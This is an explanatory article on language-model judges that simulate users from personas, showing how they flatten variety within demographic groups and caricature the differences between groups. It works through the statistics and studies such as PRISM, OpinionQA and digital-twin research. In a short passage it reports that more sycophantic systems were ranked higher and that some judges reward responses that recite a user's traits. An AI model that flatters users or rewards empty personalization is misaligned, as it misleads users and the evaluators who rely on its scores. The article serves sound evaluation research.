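# Caricature and flattened within-group variance in language-model judges that simulate users

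## Why language models are asked to judge on a user's behalf

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the output of AI systems in place of a human rater. It receives a question and one or more responses, and returns a score, a ranking or the label of the better response. The method spread mainly because of cost. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) notes that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a model produces ratings quickly and cheaply.

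An ordinary judge predicts which response people in general would call better. This can work when people mostly agree, for instance on whether a program runs. But a personalized system is supposed to give different people different responses, since a response that suits one user may annoy another. Evaluating such a system therefore requires each user's own verdict on how well its responses suit them. When users aren't available to give one, researchers describe the user in the judge's prompt and ask what that person would prefer. The description is called a persona, and a judge prompted this way is called a persona-conditioned judge.

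A language model that judges on a user's behalf can flatten a demographic group by treating everyone who shares the label as though they had the same tastes. It can also caricature the group by exaggerating whatever is thought to set it apart from others.

### What goes into the prompt

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) used a simple prompt that gave the model a user profile, the user's question and two answers, and asked it to pick the answer this user would most likely prefer. The prompt also asked for a certainty from 1 to 100, where 20 or less means the profile offers next to no evidence and above 80 means it offers direct and explicit evidence. For PRISM, a collection of real people's profiles and ratings, the profile held nine facts: age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment status, education, marital status and religion.

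In an invented example, a man asks which phone to buy. His profile says that he is 68, married, white, born and living in Britain, and retired, with a degree and no religion. Answer A compares two phones by processor, battery and years of software support. Answer B names one phone and says that it is easy to use. The judge picks B, with a certainty of 45, but the man himself gave A 85 points out of 100 and B 50. He spent his career in telecommunications, but the profile records only that he is retired, so the judge had to rely on whatever the model associates with retired men of 68. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity. Their example is that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks that person likes.

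Dong and colleagues shuffled the order of the two answers, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. They removed refusals, and also answers written by the judging model, since models favour their own text. They counted a tie when a person's two ratings were within ten points of each other.

Other researchers change the persona, the verdict or both. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) builds its prompt from examples of one evaluator's past judgments. It first asks whether this person would have a preference, then asks in which direction. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) uses types of programmer as personas, such as a beginner and an advanced user. The judge compares two models' answers on several dimensions, and the persona determines how much each dimension counts.

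The judge can also take part in the conversation. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, a self-written statement of how an AI should behave, and a self-description of values. In one condition, GPT-4o read and ranked the four conversations the participant had held with four systems. In the other, it acted as a simulated user. It received only the topic instruction the participant had received, held its own conversations with the four systems, and then ranked those conversations.

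### How common this is, and what real users cost

Personalization research routinely uses personas. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 that use personas with language models. Personalization was the most common main task, in 28 papers (44%). Only 35% of the 63 papers discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population".

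That review counts papers that use personas, but not all of those personas act as judges. The evidence on judging is looser. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, write that most evaluations of personalization have relied on synthetic personas, simulated conversations or model judges. Kirk and colleagues similarly report that researchers typically use simulated users to test methods that learn from individual users' preferences. These specialists agree in their readings of their own literature, but they cite papers and don't count them.

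Cost is only part of the reason for asking language models to judge on a user's behalf. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for a session that averaged 52 minutes. The total was about £5,500, which a funded laboratory can afford. But people judge particular responses, and the next version of the system will produce different ones, so new judgments are needed. These also have to come from the right people. The PRISM-X team needed the people whose preferences had trained one of its systems, and had to find them again after two years. Its simulated users produced about 8,500 further conversations and 25,000 judgments without any recruiting.

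Hiring strangers to judge on the user's behalf is also slow. To check the judges in *From Feelings to Metrics*, six graduate students compared answers from the persona's point of view, and each took about an hour to complete 12 comparisons, which had been chosen to be easier. Strangers also have to guess what the user would prefer. Dong and colleagues distinguish first-person judgment, which comes from the user, from third-person judgment, which comes from anyone working from a description. A language model's judgment is always third-person, so its accuracy has to be measured, and the results are sometimes discouraging. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges predicted real users' satisfaction with a personalized research tool no better than a rule that always guesses the more common answer.

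### Flattening and caricature

Suppose many people rate the plain recommendation, answer B to the phone question, from 0 to 100. Retired users average 62, but their ratings run from 20 to 95. Users in their twenties average 58, and their ratings vary just as much.

A judge flattens groups when its predictions vary less within each group than the users' real ratings do. For example, if ratings average 62 among retired users and 58 among young ones, a judge that predicts 62 for every retired user and 58 for every young one gets both averages right but misses the differences between individuals, which are most of what personalization is about. A judge caricatures groups when it exaggerates the difference between them. In the same example, its predictions might vary as widely within each group as the real ratings do but average 80 for retired users and 40 for young ones, which turns a gap of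 4 points into a gap of 40.

So each error can occur alone, but the two also combine easily because one shortcut can produce both. If the model associates a single typical answer with each label (a group prototype) and predicts that answer for every member, all variety within the group disappears. If the prototype is also a stereotype, the predicted differences between groups grow as well, and the judge predicts 80 for every retired user and 40 for every young one.

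*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives a real example of the combination. Four men and four women rated, on a five-point scale, the offensiveness of an angry Reddit comment about religious men who want laws on what women may do with their bodies. The researchers then gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the profile of a man or of a woman and recorded the probability it assigned to each rating.

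| Rating | Four men | Four women | Model, man profile | Model, woman profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive at all | 0 | 2 | 12% | 84% |
| Second point | 2 | 0 | 46% | 13% |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 28% | 2% |
| Fourth point | 0 | 0 | 13% | 1% |
| Very offensive | 0 | 1 | 1% | 0% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the four men's ratings and the four women's ratings both average 0.375. The model's probabilities imply an average of about 0.36 for the man and 0.05 for the woman, a gap that doesn't exist between the raters' averages. The women also disagreed sharply, with one choosing the top of the scale, while the model put 84% of its probability for the woman on the bottom. The flattening affects only the women, since the probabilities for the man are if anything more spread out than the four men's ratings. Eight raters and one comment are too few to support a general conclusion, but the example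 shows what both errors look like in a judge's output.

Both complaints are older than personalized judging. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) argued that models standing in for people in research will both misportray and flatten demographic groups, and supported this with studies of four models and 3,200 participants across 16 identities. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put American survey questions to nine models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically placed more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden was 99%. They called this "caricatures", although reducing Democrats' varied opinions to one answer is equally a form of flattening.

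That model is long obsolete, but the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models still matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow instructions, often guided by human ratings of its answers. Santurkar and colleagues found the extreme concentration in a tuned model. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison on current open models, testing most of them in both versions. They measured spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when it is spread evenly across all five. Base models averaged 0.919 and instruction-tuned models 0.274.

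Researchers nearly always use instruction-tuned judges, because a judge has to follow the prompt and return a verdict in the required form. Switching to base models is not a simple fix. An entropy of 0.919 is close to an even guess over the five answers, and a judge that spreads probability across the answers because it can't distinguish between people has not captured their variety. When the prompt contained no profile, the tuned models matched human ratings better than the base models did, by 0.077 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

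### Why this is not a question about flattery

Much of the worry about personalized AI concerns sycophancy, meaning responses that agree too readily or praise without cause. Sycophancy is a property of the response, while flattening and caricature are errors in the judge's prediction about the user. If a user enjoys flattery and the judge predicts that, the judge is accurate even if the response is sycophantic. In the phone example, the judge is wrong even though neither answer is flattering.

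PRISM-X found that more sycophantic systems had better odds of being ranked first, and that the effect was about as strong for simulated users as for real ones. But the simulated users fell well short in predicting how individual participants ranked the systems, and their messages were far more alike than those of the people they simulated.

Some responses announce that they are personalized, with an opening such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Zhang and colleagues found that several open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) scored these responses higher than responses without the announcement. Human raters' scores differed by only 0.03 on a five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, scoring responses with the announcement 0.39 lower. The human ratings are also third-person, since three annotators rated responses meant for other people. Even so,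 a judge that rewards the mere mention of a user's traits will overrate any system that recites them.

### Two records of what people really answered

Detecting these errors in a judge requires real people's answers paired with descriptions of those people. Two datasets supply much of this material.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant first filled in a survey with their demographics, a description of their values, and a short statement of how an AI should behave. Participants then had 8,011 conversations in total with 21 language models. Some conversations were on any topic, some on the participant's values, and some on a controversial issue. The participant wrote the opening message, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded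 a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. The sample leans white, Western and educated, and all participants speak English. The models date from 2023 and were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer.

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls, each typically with thousands of respondents. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, along with the respondents' answers and demographics, and breaks the answers down by 60 American groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. It has no model responses, so to use it for a personalized judge, Dong and colleagues had the model predict which of two survey answers a given respondent had chosen.

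PRISM records what the judge is supposed to predict, a particular person's opinion of particular responses. But its participants wrote their own questions, so two people in the same group have hardly ever rated the same response, and the data don't directly show how much they would disagree about it. OpinionQA does show the disagreement within each group, because hundreds or thousands of people answered the identical question. But these were pollsters' questions about topics like politics or family life, and a person's views on gun laws are an uncertain guide to which of two chatbot answers that person would prefer.

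## Deciding what the judge should predict: one person, a group average or a spread of answers

A judge can predict individuals' ratings fairly well and still misstate the spread of answers in their group, and the reverse can also happen. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the judge was supposed to predict before calling its output flattened or caricatured.

A judge can predict one person's answer, a group's mean answer, or a group's distribution of answers, meaning the share of members who give each one. In the phone example, the judge that predicts 62 for every retired user gets the group's mean exactly right but its distribution badly wrong. If the judge knows nothing else about a retired man, 62 is a sensible guess for his answer, though it may still be off by 40 points.

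For personalized evaluation, the judge needs to predict the individual's answer. Much of the research on language models as stand-ins for people compares group distributions instead, and good results there don't carry over to individuals. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement among annotators, the people who label texts for research. It sorts methods by what they predict and warns against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about a person from a fact about their group.

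### Why good predictions vary less than people do

The law of total variance connects these targets. Write Y for a person's answer and X for the persona. Then:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

The first term on the right is the variance in answers among people who share a persona, averaged over all personas. The second term is the variance of each persona's mean answer across personas. If the persona is only a demographic label, the two terms are the within-group and between-group variances.

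Suppose that half the people rating the phone answer are retired and half are in their twenties. The retired people's mean rating is 62, the younger people's is 58, and the standard deviation within each group is 20 points. The variance within each group is then 20², or 400. Each group's mean is 2 points from the overall mean of 60, so the variance between groups is 2², or 4. The total variance is 404, and differences between the groups account for only about 1% of it.

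If the evaluator scores predictions by squared error, the best prediction for each person is E[Y|X], the mean for that person's persona, so the best predictions vary only as much as the persona means do. In the phone example, they have a standard deviation of 2 points, against about 20 for the real ratings. A judge given only the persona label would make larger errors if its predictions varied more than this, so low spread alone doesn't prove that a judge is doing anything wrong.

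*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides evidence for this defence. Powdthavee gave six current models the profiles of 93,901 respondents to the World Values Survey and had them predict each person's life satisfaction as a whole number from 1 to 10. Within income groups, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers. But linear regression and lasso (a form of regression that drops weak predictors) also compressed the spread, even though Powdthavee had trained them on real answers. Powdthavee also prompted the models for the answer each person would most likely give, which is a best guess.

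The defence doesn't apply when an evaluator collects one best guess per person and then treats the collection as a simulated population. It also doesn't justify exaggerated differences between groups' predicted means, because the best mean predictions, averaged over a group, equal the group's own mean. The defence is weaker when personas are more detailed. If the personas describe one retiree who worked in telecommunications and another who never owned a computer, and the judge still predicts 62 for both, it has probably failed to use relevant information.

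In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey by 31 facts each, 21 of them personal values, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each respondent. The models' answers had 87% and 62% of the variance in the real answers, which is too little for a simulated population. It is also far too much for predictions of the average answer among people with the same facts. A regression on those facts explained 19% of the variance in the real answers, so ideal predictions of the average would have had roughly 19% of that variance.

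The additional variance didn't come from predicting individuals more accurately. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the regression's estimate of the typical answer for each profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. The regression's estimates correlated at 0.44 with those actual answers, though the regression had the advantage of being fitted to other respondents' answers.

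### When the best guess is a caricature

The conflict is sharper when the judge chooses between two responses. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and 60% of group 1 and 45% of group 2 prefer response A to response B. Overall, 52.5% prefer A. If a preference for A counts as 1 and a preference for B as 0, the total variance is 0.525 × 0.475, or 0.249. Each group's share is 7.5 percentage points from the overall share, so the variance between groups is 0.075², or 0.0056. That is about 2% of the total, and the other 98% is disagreement within the groups.

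A judge that sees only the group label and must name one response is most accurate when it names each group's majority choice, which is A for group 1 and B for group 2. It is then right for 60% of group 1 and 55% of group 2. But anyone who counts its verdicts will conclude that 100% of group 1 and 0% of group 2 prefer A. This count exaggerates the gap between the groups from 15 points to 100 and hides all variation within them.

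The table compares this judge with two others that have the same information. The squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's number for A and the person's choice, coded 1 or 0.

| What the judge returns | Correct choices | Gap between groups | Variety within groups | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's majority choice | 57.5% | 100 points | None | 0.425 |
| The probability of A, 60% or 45% | 57.5%, taking the likelier response | 15 points | Expressed in the probability | 0.244 |
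| A random draw with that probability | 51.3% | About 15 points | As in the real groups | 0.488 |

A judge that ignored the labels and always answered 50% would have a squared error of 0.25. The majority judge's squared error is much higher, although no judge could be more accurate. Checking the overall spread wouldn't reveal the problem either, because half its verdicts are A and half are B. That gives a variance of 0.25, almost the same as the real 0.249, but all of it lies between the groups.

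The same reversal appears with real survey answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares predicted and actual distributions by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Putting all the probability on each group's actual most common answer gave an average distance of 0.71, while spreading it evenly across the options gave 0.36.

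Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked panels of up to 500 simulated respondents to tick everything on a list that applied to them. With two of five models, no simulated American reported visiting an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents. A model that knows the real figure could still produce this result. If each persona's chance is about one in five, "no" is the best single answer for every persona, so the panel's total is zero. When Doudkin instead asked the same personas for the probability of each item, the average error in the panel's percentages fell by about 5 to 7 points in all eight comparisons where the population matched and respondents could tick any number of items.

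A wide gap between groups in a judge's forced choices may come entirely from requiring one answer, so the gap alone isn't evidence that the model has learned a stereotype. Using the verdicts to describe the groups would still caricature them, and the verdicts can change which system wins a comparison.

Forced choices can also hide a difference between groups. If 60% of one group and 52% of another preferred A, the best verdict would be A for both, and the group label would change nothing. This may partly explain a null result in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), in which two small open models gave single answers on behalf of real American respondents in more than 70,000 cases. Adding up to eight demographic facts to the prompt brought no clear overall gain. Results barely changed on most questions,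 and on the rest the errors shifted between subgroups.

### How much a persona can explain

A between-group share of 2% is within the range that researchers have measured. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) collected ten sets of annotations in which several people had judged each text and reported facts about themselves. They fitted a regression that separated the effect of those facts from the effect of the text. For contrast, they added a survey question on voting, which has no text effect because everyone answers the same question. The table shows a selection of the results.

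| Judgment | Explained by facts about the person | Explained by the text | Explained by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments from three platforms | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Acceptability of actions, raters in 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

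Across the ten annotation sets, facts about the person explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. A judge is given the text, so the more relevant figure is how much of the disagreement about the same text these facts explain. Leaving out the variance between texts raises the range to roughly 1% to 15%, which is still small. The vote is much more predictable partly because the personas used to predict it included political attitudes and behaviour, and partly because American voting is polarized.

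Later work mostly agrees. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed ratings of harmful language with a model that allowed each annotator to be generally stricter or more lenient. In the two datasets it analysed in full, no demographic trait or attitude had a detectable effect on its own. A few traits did affect how annotators responded to particular features of the text. For example, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. The statistical method is designed to push small effects towards zero, so these results don't show that the traits have no influence.

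*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in sexism labels, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained error together. Some demographic associations were still strong. For example, annotators from Africa were much less likely to label a tweet sexist. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of eight datasets, which found that age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators.

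Some studies report that demographics improve predictions. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that several of them compared their models only with a model given the text alone. They didn't test a model given each annotator's ID but no demographics, so the gain may have come from recognizing individuals.

None of these studies measured preferences between chatbot answers. Rating the tone of a text is closer to that task than voting is, and the results on tone ratings give little reason to expect that a demographic label will determine which answer someone prefers. Not all of the unexplained variance reflects stable personal taste. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time across four tasks.

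### What each output format can reveal

A forced choice between A and B gives the same verdict whether the judge's probability for A is 51% or 99%.

Stated probabilities keep that difference. The evaluator asks the judge to write down either the probability that this person prefers A or the share of a group that does. The two numbers should agree if the persona contains only a group label, but they often should differ if it also contains the person's past judgments. The certainty score in the prompt by Dong and colleagues is separate from these probabilities, because a judge with no evidence about which of two answers the person prefers should report very low certainty but a 50% probability for each answer.

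Stated probabilities can also be too spread out or add up to impossible totals. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), single answers had about half the standard deviation of human answers, while stated distributions had about 1.3 times the human figure. On a German survey question that allowed at most two choices, two of Doudkin's models gave probabilities that added up to 620% and 760%, while real respondents' choices added up to 192%.

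Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text, so they show how likely it is to give each answer. When Meister and colleagues told models to simulate a coin with a given bias, the token probabilities did not match the bias, although the models could state it correctly. On surveys and book preferences, GPT-4's token probabilities had an average distance of 0.55 from the real distributions, compared with 0.23 for the distributions it stated. The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every answer equal probability.

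*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found a similar contrast in three newer open models given national personas. Entropy averaged 0.77 for real respondents, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. The most likely answer was about equally accurate in both formats, so the advantage of stated distributions was in their shape. But the most likely answer differed between formats on 37% of questions, so validating a judge's stated probabilities does not validate its forced choices.

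Repeated sampling, which means sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers, measures how much a judge's verdict depends on chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to separate the variance between a model's repeated answers to one question from the variance between questions. With only one prediction per person, as in Powdthavee's study, nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from chance and how much from differences between the profiles.

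Variation between repeated runs of a model is a poor substitute for differences between people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 pairs of persona and survey question, running each pair 50 times. In 57% of the pairs, it gave the same answer every time. In a separate test, they instructed it to answer A 70% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When Suchecki and Florès repeated their prompts with GPT-5-mini, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the personas left unexplained. Even if runs varied more, the variation would be noise unless it corresponded to real differences between users.

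The advantage of stating a distribution depends on the model. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled from them, but models built to simulate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three base models with their further-trained versions on an American survey about economics. The base models were better at answering as individual respondents, while the further-trained versions were generally better at estimating the population's answers directly.

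### Matching the output and the error measure to the target

The first step is to write down what the judge should predict, including whose answer it is and to what question. "Which of these two answers would this user prefer?" is specific enough, but "How do retired users feel about plain answers?" could refer to the group's average or its distribution of answers, and the evaluator has to say which. The output format and the error measure follow from that choice.

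| Target | Ask the judge for | Measure the error by | Spread to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | A forced choice | Share of individual choices predicted correctly | Often less variety than among people |
| The chance that one person prefers A | A stated probability | Squared error against the person's actual choice | Only as much as the persona supports |
| One person's rating | The expected rating | Squared error against that person's rating | Less than among people |
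| A group's mean | The mean, or the average of members' expected ratings | Difference from the group's real mean, and from the real gap between groups | Not applicable |
| A group's distribution | The share giving each answer | Total variation distance, or for ordered scales a distance that also counts how far apart the answers are | The same as among people |

The best prediction depends on the error measure. It is the most common answer for accuracy, the median for absolute error, and the mean for squared error. A judge tuned for one of these measures will look distorted when scored by another, even if it uses the persona as well as possible.

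Each score also needs a comparison with a judge that has no persona. In the 60/45 example, always answering A is right 52.5% of the time, so knowing everyone's group label adds only 5 points. For group distributions, simulating respondents can do worse than using no persona. In nine matched comparisons, Doudkin asked the same models to estimate the population's percentages without simulating anyone, and the average error was 6.3 points, against 12.4 for panels of simulated respondents who ticked options. Reproducing a published distribution therefore does not show that a panel can predict any individual in it.

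## Testing whether the judge leaves out variety within a group

To test whether a judge flattens a group, an evaluator has to know how much the group's members really disagree about the same response. PRISM seldom includes this information, so the evaluator will usually need to collect new judgments. For the phone question, that means asking groups of retired and young users to judge answers A and B.

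### Running the test

1. Choose the items, each of them a response to rate or a pair to choose between, and have several members of each group judge every item.
2. Give the judge each person's own persona and record one prediction per person and item.
3. For each item, compare the spread of the predictions within a group with the spread of that group's real answers.
4. Repeat the judge's predictions, and if possible the human judgments, to find out how much of each spread is noise.

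A small panel gives only a rough estimate of how much a group's ratings vary. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a standard deviation estimated from n people is typically off by about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its true value, which is 24% for ten people and 7% for a hundred. With ten people per group, one item can reveal only severe flattening, but if the judge's ratings show the same shortfall in spread on dozens of items, it is hard to dismiss as chance.

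The spread of the judge's predictions has to be compared with the spread of the real ratings within each group. When both groups are pooled, the predictions of the judge that gives 80 for every retired user and 40 for every young one have a standard deviation of 20, almost the same as the real ratings' 20.1.

To remove the judge's own noise, the evaluator takes the total variance of the predictions and subtracts the average variance across repeated runs of the same prompt. The wording must stay fixed during these runs because paraphrasing can add variation of its own. Jang and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for a main news source 200 times with one prompt, and 200 times with a mix of ten paraphrases. The paraphrases roughly doubled the entropy of the answers, from 1.65 to 3.38.

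People's answers are noisy too. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed a survey in which about 2,000 Americans answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Of the variance in how people departed from each question's average answer, 61.2% persisted. If the same share persisted within a demographic group, a judge that captured every stable opinion would have 61% of the human variance, or 78% of the human standard deviation, and any further spread would be noise.

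A judge that gives best guesses should fall well short even of that, since its persona leaves most differences unexplained. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, estimated how far short by grouping World Values Survey respondents whose 60-word personas matched except for exact age, then calculating how much of the spread in each country the personas could account for. An ideal best guesser would have kept 31% of the human standard deviation on average. A 70-billion-parameter model that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers kept more than the ideal guesser would have in nine of twelve countries. But in Nigeria it kept 11% where the ideal was 31%, and in Ethiopia 16% where the ideal was 38%. Best guessing can't explain those two results, because the model's answers didn't reflect differences that were in its prompts.

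### What each measure can miss

The variance ratio is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the real answers, for one group and one item. It is 1 when the two variances are equal and 0 when everyone gets the same prediction. Many studies instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of the variance ratio, so a reported 0.5 means that the predictions have only a quarter of the real variance. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, had GPT-4 simulate 500 Americans answering whether their medical records are kept private. The standard deviation was 0.32, compared with 1.18 among real people, so the variance ratio was 0.07. Part of this difference may arise because the real people were Philadelphia jurors surveyed about twenty years earlier, not the people the personas described.

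Normalized entropy, which Occhipinti and colleagues used to compare models, is −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K, where K is the number of possible answers and pₖ is the share of responses that give answer k. Coverage of minority answers is the share of answers that the judge predicts for at least one person, among those that at least 5% of the group gave.

Bad predictions can easily score well on any one of these measures. In the invented example below, 100 members of a divided group rate a response from 1 to 5, and three judges predict their ratings.

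| | Number of people at ratings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Variance ratio | Normalized entropy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 40, 5, 10, 5, 40 | 1 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 |
| Judge that crowds the middle | 5, 40, 40, 10, 5 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 |
| Judge that predicts only extremes | 71, 0, 0, 0, 29 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 2 of 5 |
| Judge that nearly always predicts 3 | 1, 1, 96, 1, 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 5 of 5 |

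Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the ratings, so it need not fall when a judge's ratings crowd the middle of the scale. The variance ratio doesn't measure how many different answers there are. A single stray prediction is enough for an answer to count as covered, and coverage rises with the number of predictions, so the human and model samples have to be the same size. When the judge chooses between two responses, variance and entropy both depend only on the share choosing A, and both are the same at 70% as at 30%. A judge that gives A 70% of a group's choices therefore passes both tests even if the real share is 30%.

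None of the three measures depends on who gave which answer. If the judge predicted every rating correctly and the evaluator then shuffled the predictions among the group's members, all three scores would still be perfect. A stricter version of coverage helps by counting, among the people who actually gave a minority answer, how many the judge predicted correctly.

Items on which people agree need separate treatment. On the question of how important family is in life, the models that Ziaei compared item by item had less than a quarter of the human standard deviation. The lost spread is harmless there, because nearly everyone gives the same answer and the models were still right about 88% to 90% of the time. *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models predict human answers more accurately where those answers have low entropy, so a test made mostly of uncontroversial items will make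 a judge look better than it is.

Checking one item at a time can also miss simulated people whose answers are implausible in combination. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured whether each real respondent's full set of answers had a close match among the simulated ones. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently from the human totals, ignoring all connections between a person's opinions.

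### Groups described only by a label

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people to study 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as if they were members. The researchers told each model to speak from the perspective of, for instance, a Black woman living in America, and had it answer each question 100 times. They compared human and model answers on what life is like for a member of the group, what the person thinks about issues such as immigration, whether certain messages are toxic, and how to rewrite a gloomy message in a positive way.

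All the answers were free text. The researchers measured their diversity in four ways:

- the share of words and word pairs in an answer that occurred in fewer than 5% of the other 99 answers
- the average distance in meaning between two answers, calculated from embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers
- the total variance of those embeddings
- the number of points on a five-point scale that the 100 answers covered

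For nearly every combination of model, identity and measure, the models' answers were less diverse than the group members' own. Answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five points on the scale. Part of that gap may come from the coding, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. The other three measures don't depend on this coding. A few participants had probably used a chatbot to write their answers, which would make the human answers look less diverse than they were.

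The models' answers also often resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own words. On the question about everyday life, each identity had 24 comparisons, one for each pairing of six similarity measures with four models. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, they were significantly closer in more than half the comparisons for women, Generation Z, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but in under a third for White people. GPT-4, answering about immigration as someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the fact that people seldom state their identity when they write online, so text that names a group may well come from outsiders.

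On the toxicity and rewriting tasks, which are closest to a judge's work, changing the identity barely changed the answers. The resemblance to outsiders therefore disappeared, but the answers still lacked diversity.

The study used old models. The GPT versions date from June 2023, the other two were 7-billion-parameter open models, and all the runs took place in July and August of that year. All 100 answers for an identity also came from the same prompt, so they could differ only by chance, whereas the 100 people had different lives. The study shows that sampling repeatedly from a label doesn't reproduce a group. It doesn't show whether a judge would still flatten people if it were given more information about each of them.

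### People described in detail

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model far more information about each person. Their digital twins were copies of GPT-4.1, each prompted with about 128,000 characters of one real person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The 1,784 people then took part in 19 new studies, and the twins answered the same questions. The twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140 of those.

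When a persona gives only a group label, predictions may be identical because the prompts are identical. Here each prompt described one person at length, so a lack of distinguishing detail can't be the whole explanation.

The count of 154 is still a poor measure of how badly the twins performed. In most of the same data, Ahn and colleagues found that the typical twin prediction had 63% of the human standard deviation. They also fitted a regression to the same personal records and to other participants' answers, and it explained 9% of the differences between people. Best guesses of that quality would have only about 30% of the human standard deviation. The twins therefore varied less than people, but about twice as much as such guesses would. Their larger failing was that this variation had so little to do with the individuals, since their predictions explained just 4.4% of the differences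 between people.

Peng and colleagues also compared whole samples, so their results don't show how much of the missing spread is among people with similar profiles. The European survey data of Suchecki and Florès make it possible to separate out that part. The table divides the variance into the part that a regression on the 31 persona facts explains and the part it doesn't, with the total human variance set at 100.

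| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 19.2 | 80.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 25.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8 | 14.7 | 61.5 |

People with similar profiles differ about three times as much in reality as they do in Gemini's predictions, even though Gemini's total of 87 would pass a casual check. Across the 15 questions, the models' answers also varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real answers.

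### When the pattern survives, and whether rescaling helps

The amount of missing spread varies widely. Across four datasets, Ahn and colleagues found typical standard deviations between 49% and 99% of the human standard deviation, while *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports only about 24% on World Values Survey questions. A judge that understates the spread in every group can still correctly identify which groups are more divided.

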